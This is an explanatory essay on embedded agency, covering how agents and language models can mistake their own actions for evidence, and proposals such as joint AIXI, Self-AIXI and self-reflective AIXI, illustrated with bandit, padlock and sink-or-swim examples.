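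In the two-box game, looking inside a box ends the error, but the error can last longer when the expert is less reliable. Ortega and colleagues also consider a game with five levers. The best one gives a reward with probability 0.75, and each of the others does so with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model keeps pulling one lever and never gets a reward. If it mistakes each pull for one of the expert's, the pull favours "this lever is the best" by 6 to 1, while the missing reward counts against it by only 3 to 1, so each unrewarded pull doubles the odds it assigns to that lever being the best.

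| Unpaid pulls of the same lever | Probability that it is the best, counting pulls as evidence | Probability that it is the best, counting pulls as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

In their simulations, a model that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong lever in two of three runs. In one run it pulled the same bad lever 19 times out of 20 and got five rewards. A model that treated its pulls as interventions chose the best lever in at least eight of the last ten rounds of each of its three runs. With only three runs per model, the simulations illustrate the argument but are a weak test of it. Treating actions as interventions when choosing them amounts to Thompson sampling, which explores by drawing a hypothesis at random and acting on it.

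The model with the bad lever is deluded in the strict sense, because it keeps its false belief by misreading the evidence. It has not deceived itself, since it doesn't pull the lever in order to believe anything. An agent that wanted to believe a lever was good could exploit the same error by pulling that lever repeatedly, but only if it failed to notice that this wish caused the pulls. Ortega and colleagues do not discuss that case.

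AIXI cannot make this mistake, because it already treats every action as an intervention.

### Tests on neural networks

Ortega and colleagues proposed teaching a model to treat its actions as interventions by letting it choose its own actions, then asking an expert what they would have done in the same situation. This requires an expert who can answer, and Ortega and colleagues did not know how to do it from recordings alone. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes later methods that deal with hidden causes, several of which also need an expert or a simulator that responds to the learner.

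Another approach is to train the model on the results of its own actions. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, using a small neural network and a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, while the other five get new random settings each time. The network learned from games by experts who knew the whole code, so it learned that a player who flips one of those five switches has put it in the right position. When the network played by itself, it could only guess these settings, but it predicted that its guesses would open the padlock.

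Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between the network's predicted and true chances of success with a quantity that is zero when the two agree. Further training on the network's own games, labelled by whether the padlock had opened, made it less overconfident, reducing the gap from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because no action could reveal the random settings in advance.

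Language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, might make the same mistake with their own words. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that can't identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text that the model continues. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may treat its guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeat the claim with more confidence.

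In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested how a model's earlier answer affects its later one. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again, either showing or hiding the first answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. When it saw its first answer and received no advice, it never changed it. The first answer gave the model no new evidence, because the same model had produced it from the same question.

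We would expect this from a model that mistakes its own words for an informed person's. Kumaran and colleagues instead attribute it to a drive to stay consistent with earlier commitments, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. They also found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, which the mistake with the boxes would not explain.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related effect in long tasks, where models make more errors when their own past errors are in the context. Showing the model only its most recent turns improved its performance, but asking it to check its work did not remove the effect. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect did not depend on the size of the model, but it disappeared when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. This may be because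 mistakes in human writing are a sign of a careless author, so a model that has learned to continue such writing predicts more of them. The author's carelessness would then be the hidden cause, as the expert's knowledge was in the two-box game.

A language model can treat its own words as interventions only if it can tell them from words written by others. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that many models can. It compared models trained only to predict text with models trained further as assistants. The assistants predicted the next word more confidently when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's, while the models without assistant training showed no such difference. Among the assistants, the difference was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and clear at about 70 billion.

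This recognition does not prove that the assistants handle their own words correctly, since a model that mistook its own guess for good evidence would also become more confident. G. and Lindsey also found that training on text the model had not written was enough to produce the effect, so a model can learn to recognise its own text without training on its own outputs. This doesn't show that the model would also lose its false confidence.

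### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and percepts as one sequence. It gives some weight to every program that could generate the whole sequence, and plans ahead as AIXI does. One difficulty is that none of these programs can perform the calculation that chooses the agent's actions. They still gain and lose weight according to how well they predict those actions, which affects what the agent expects to perceive.

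Suppose an agent treats its own actions as evidence, and each percept copies the agent's latest action. The hypothesis "Copy" predicts every percept with certainty but gives each of the two possible actions a probability of 0.5. The hypothesis "Habit" gives a probability of 0.9 to each action the agent takes and 0.9 to the percept matching it. At each step, before rescaling, Copy's weight is multiplied by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and Habit's by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If they start with equal weights, Habit's weight is 0.92 after five steps, although Copy predicted every percept better. If the agent had updated only on its percepts, Habit's weight would have fallen to 0.37.

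A third hypothesis that predicted the actions as well as Habit and the percepts as well as Copy would eventually overtake Habit. Such a hypothesis exists if a program can generate the actions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that without this guarantee, the agent's predictions may never converge. Even in a world where the percept copies the action, some sequences of actions make the joint mixture's probability for the correct percept fall clearly below 1 again and again, and its probability for the whole sequence of percepts tends to zero.

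AIXI's ordinary mixture does not fail in this way. It includes the copying world with some fixed weight, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts can never fall below that weight. It can therefore give a very low probability to the percept that actually occurs only a limited number of times.

The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but Joint AIXI picks its own, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce such a harmful sequence. Wyeth and Hutter also have a weak positive result. If the agent rescales its probabilities at every step to compensate for hypotheses that may stop, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

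They also describe a compromise that keeps the joint hypotheses but changes their weights only according to how well they predict percepts. This mixture always gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them, so it can learn whatever AIXI's mixture can. The drawback is that the agent can no longer use its own actions to help choose between hypotheses.

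A reflective oracle lets an agent include its own policy among its hypotheses, so the agent no longer has to treat its actions as though an adversary had picked them.

### When an action is good evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and others, argues that an embedded agent *should* learn from its own actions, because other agents may resemble it. Two AI systems may be copies of the same model, or may have found similar solutions to similar problems. The paper's agents form beliefs about "universes", each of which includes both the environment and the agent, so an agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts.

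The standard example is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent knows that its copy will choose as it does, so cooperating is evidence that it will get 3 and defecting is evidence that it will get 1. Under evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the action that would be the best news, so it cooperates. Under causal decision theory, the agent treats its choice as an intervention and holds the copy's choice fixed. It then defects, because defecting gets it 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects.

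The two theories can agree on every fact, including that a defecting agent's copy has probably defected too, but they disagree about whether this should affect the agent's choice. The agent's belief that its copy will do the same is true, whereas the model's belief about the prize in the two-box game was false. The data in that game linked the prize to the expert's choices, but the model was not choosing as the expert did. Here, the copy's choice is linked to the agent's own.

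Meulemans and others prove that if the agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, its predictions converge on the truth for the actions it actually takes. They also construct such a prior, as an alternative to reflective oracles. This prior favours universes with short descriptions, and two similar agents are easier to describe than two different ones, so the agent expects some similarity between agents from the start.

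An agent could wrongly believe that the other player is a copy of itself and never find out. Suppose the other player is a simple program that always cooperates. The agent cooperates and so does the program, just as a copy would have. The agent collects 3 per round and never learns that defecting would have earned it 5. Meulemans and others allow for such beliefs in a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, where each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices relate to those of other agents. Their agents get close to one of these equilibria, but need further conditions to reach one based on the true similarities between agents.

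### Agents that predict themselves and plan one step ahead

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agent called Self-AIXI that keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. It has a mixture $\xi$ over possible environments, which it updates on percepts, and a mixture $\zeta$ over policies it might be following, which it updates on actions. This prevents the mistake with the boxes, because the agent's actions never change its beliefs about the environment.

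AIXI chooses an action by planning all its later actions too. Self-AIXI plans only the next one, and uses $\zeta$ to predict the rest:

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

Here $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The chosen action is at least as good as the average of the actions $\zeta$ predicted. The agent adds this action to its history, $\zeta$ learns from it, and the next choice builds on the improvement. Catt and colleagues wanted a theory of programs such as AlphaZero, which learn to predict the good moves they find by searching. In their experiments, a scaled-down Self-AIXI outperformed a scaled-down AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

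Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI under two assumptions. The first is that the agent's true policy is among those it considers, which Wyeth says reflective oracles can guarantee. The second is that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that it does not underestimate the value of actions it avoids much more than the value of actions it takes. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this second assumption holds except in exotic cases, but Wyeth objects that it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

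Wyeth's own version, *self-reflective AIXI*, goes back to a joint mixture over actions and percepts, but with a reflective oracle. It also plans one step ahead. He shows that, with the oracle, the probabilities that separate and joint mixtures give to any history differ by at most a constant factor, so the choice between them matters less than it seems. An agent that starts with either view of itself can learn that the other fits better.

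Planning one step ahead lets self-reflective AIXI allow for interference with its later actions. Suppose the cleaning robot has to enter the room before it can clean it. AIXI values entering at 1, because it plans to clean. Self-reflective AIXI predicts from its record that it will knock over a barrel half the time, so it values entering at 0.5 and instead sweeps the corridor, which is worth 0.6. It doesn't need hardened AIXI's special procedure for recomputing its past choices. But it assumes that it controls its present action. If something always swapped two of the agent's actions, hardened AIXI could learn to choose one in order to perform the other, while self-reflective AIXI would choose the action it wanted and perform the other.

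### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its later actions may predict them wrongly. Wyeth illustrates this with an example suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on one island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose that staying is worth 0.5, swimming across 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, so it values jumping at 1. A one-step planner multiplies each outcome by the probability it gives to its own behaviour. If it thinks it has a 0.4 chance of swimming, then jumping is worth

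$$0.4\times 1 + 0.6\times 0 = 0.4$$

which is less than 0.5, so it stays. Once in the water it would certainly choose to swim, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0, but it never gets there. Each time it stays, it confirms its prediction that it would stay and learns nothing about what it would do in the water. The assumption of Catt and colleagues fails here, since the agent's estimate is right for staying but 0.6 too low for jumping.

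Wyeth tried to solve this problem with self-trust. His main theorem states that, in deterministic environments, the agent will do almost as well as possible if it is confident enough that it will keep following its own policy. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions that it does not take. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but thinks it might be repaired with a special kind of reflective oracle. His post still included this correction in May 2026.

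An invented example shows how an agent can misjudge an action even when it is almost certain that it follows its own policy. Suppose that policy is to stay on the island, but to swim if it ever finds itself in the water. The agent gives a weight of 0.99 to "I follow my own policy" and 0.01 to "something else controls me", in which case it jumps half the time and then swims with probability 0.4. To value jumping, the agent works out what it would expect after seeing itself jump. Its own policy never jumps, so the weight of the first hypothesis falls to 0 and that of the second rises to 1. The agent therefore values jumping at 0.4 and stays. It would do the same if the 0.01 were a millionth, which supports Wyeth's doubt about the theorem.

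If the agent treated the jump as an intervention, it would keep the original weights and value jumping at 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.994. Instead, it attributes its own deliberate choice to an intruder, which is the reverse of the mistake in the boxes example, where the model attributed its own random choice to an expert. But if the agent found itself in the water without having decided to jump, it would be right to suspect interference. It therefore needs to know whether it chose the action, as well as which action took place.

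### Delusion or reasonable self-doubt?

If nothing would make the agent sink, its belief that it would probably drown is false, and the belief persists even though one jump would correct it. That is a delusion, as when an agent with a bad prior believes that touching the lever leads to hell, except that this belief concerns the agent's own behaviour. It is not self-deception, because it serves no goal and leaves the agent 0.5 worse off. If something in the water would make the agent sink six times out of ten, the same belief is accurate and the agent is right to stay.

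The source of the 0.4 figure therefore matters. An agent with enough computing power can work out that it would *choose* to swim, so the only remaining question is whether its body would carry out the choice. The figure would be reasonable if the agent had often seen its choices fail in similar conditions, but not if the agent had got it from watching weaker swimmers.

Douglas and colleagues give an example of the second kind. In each of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. A model trained on their games and asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. Yet whenever it does, it plays two more diamonds and wins, because the only winning games it has seen that start with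 a diamond are those with three diamonds.

Training the model on its own winning games corrects the error. The share of games that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. This works because the model sometimes starts with a diamond, which produces evidence of how well it plays afterwards. The agent on the island always takes the action that looks best, so it never produces the evidence it needs. Douglas and colleagues also tried the method on noughts and crosses against a random opponent. Two rounds of further training raised the model's average score when it moved first from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half.

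Whether self-distrust does more good than harm depends on how often something would interfere. The table compares an agent that always jumps with one that always stays.

| Chance that something makes the agent sink | Average reward if it jumps | Reward if it stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Self-distrust leaves the agent up to 0.5 worse off when nothing interferes and almost 0.5 better off when interference is nearly certain. But staying by mistake is easier to correct than jumping by mistake, because an agent that stays can still change its mind, whereas one that jumps may drown. This favours some caution in an agent that knows little about itself, but only if it has another way to learn.

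Wyeth argues that if interference always has at least some fixed chance of producing each possible action, self-reflective AIXI will eventually value its actions correctly. Similarly, an agent that occasionally fell into the water by accident would find out whether it swims, although it might drown. Practising in shallow water would be safer, but it would only be a useful test if whatever might make the agent sink in deep water also operates in the shallows.
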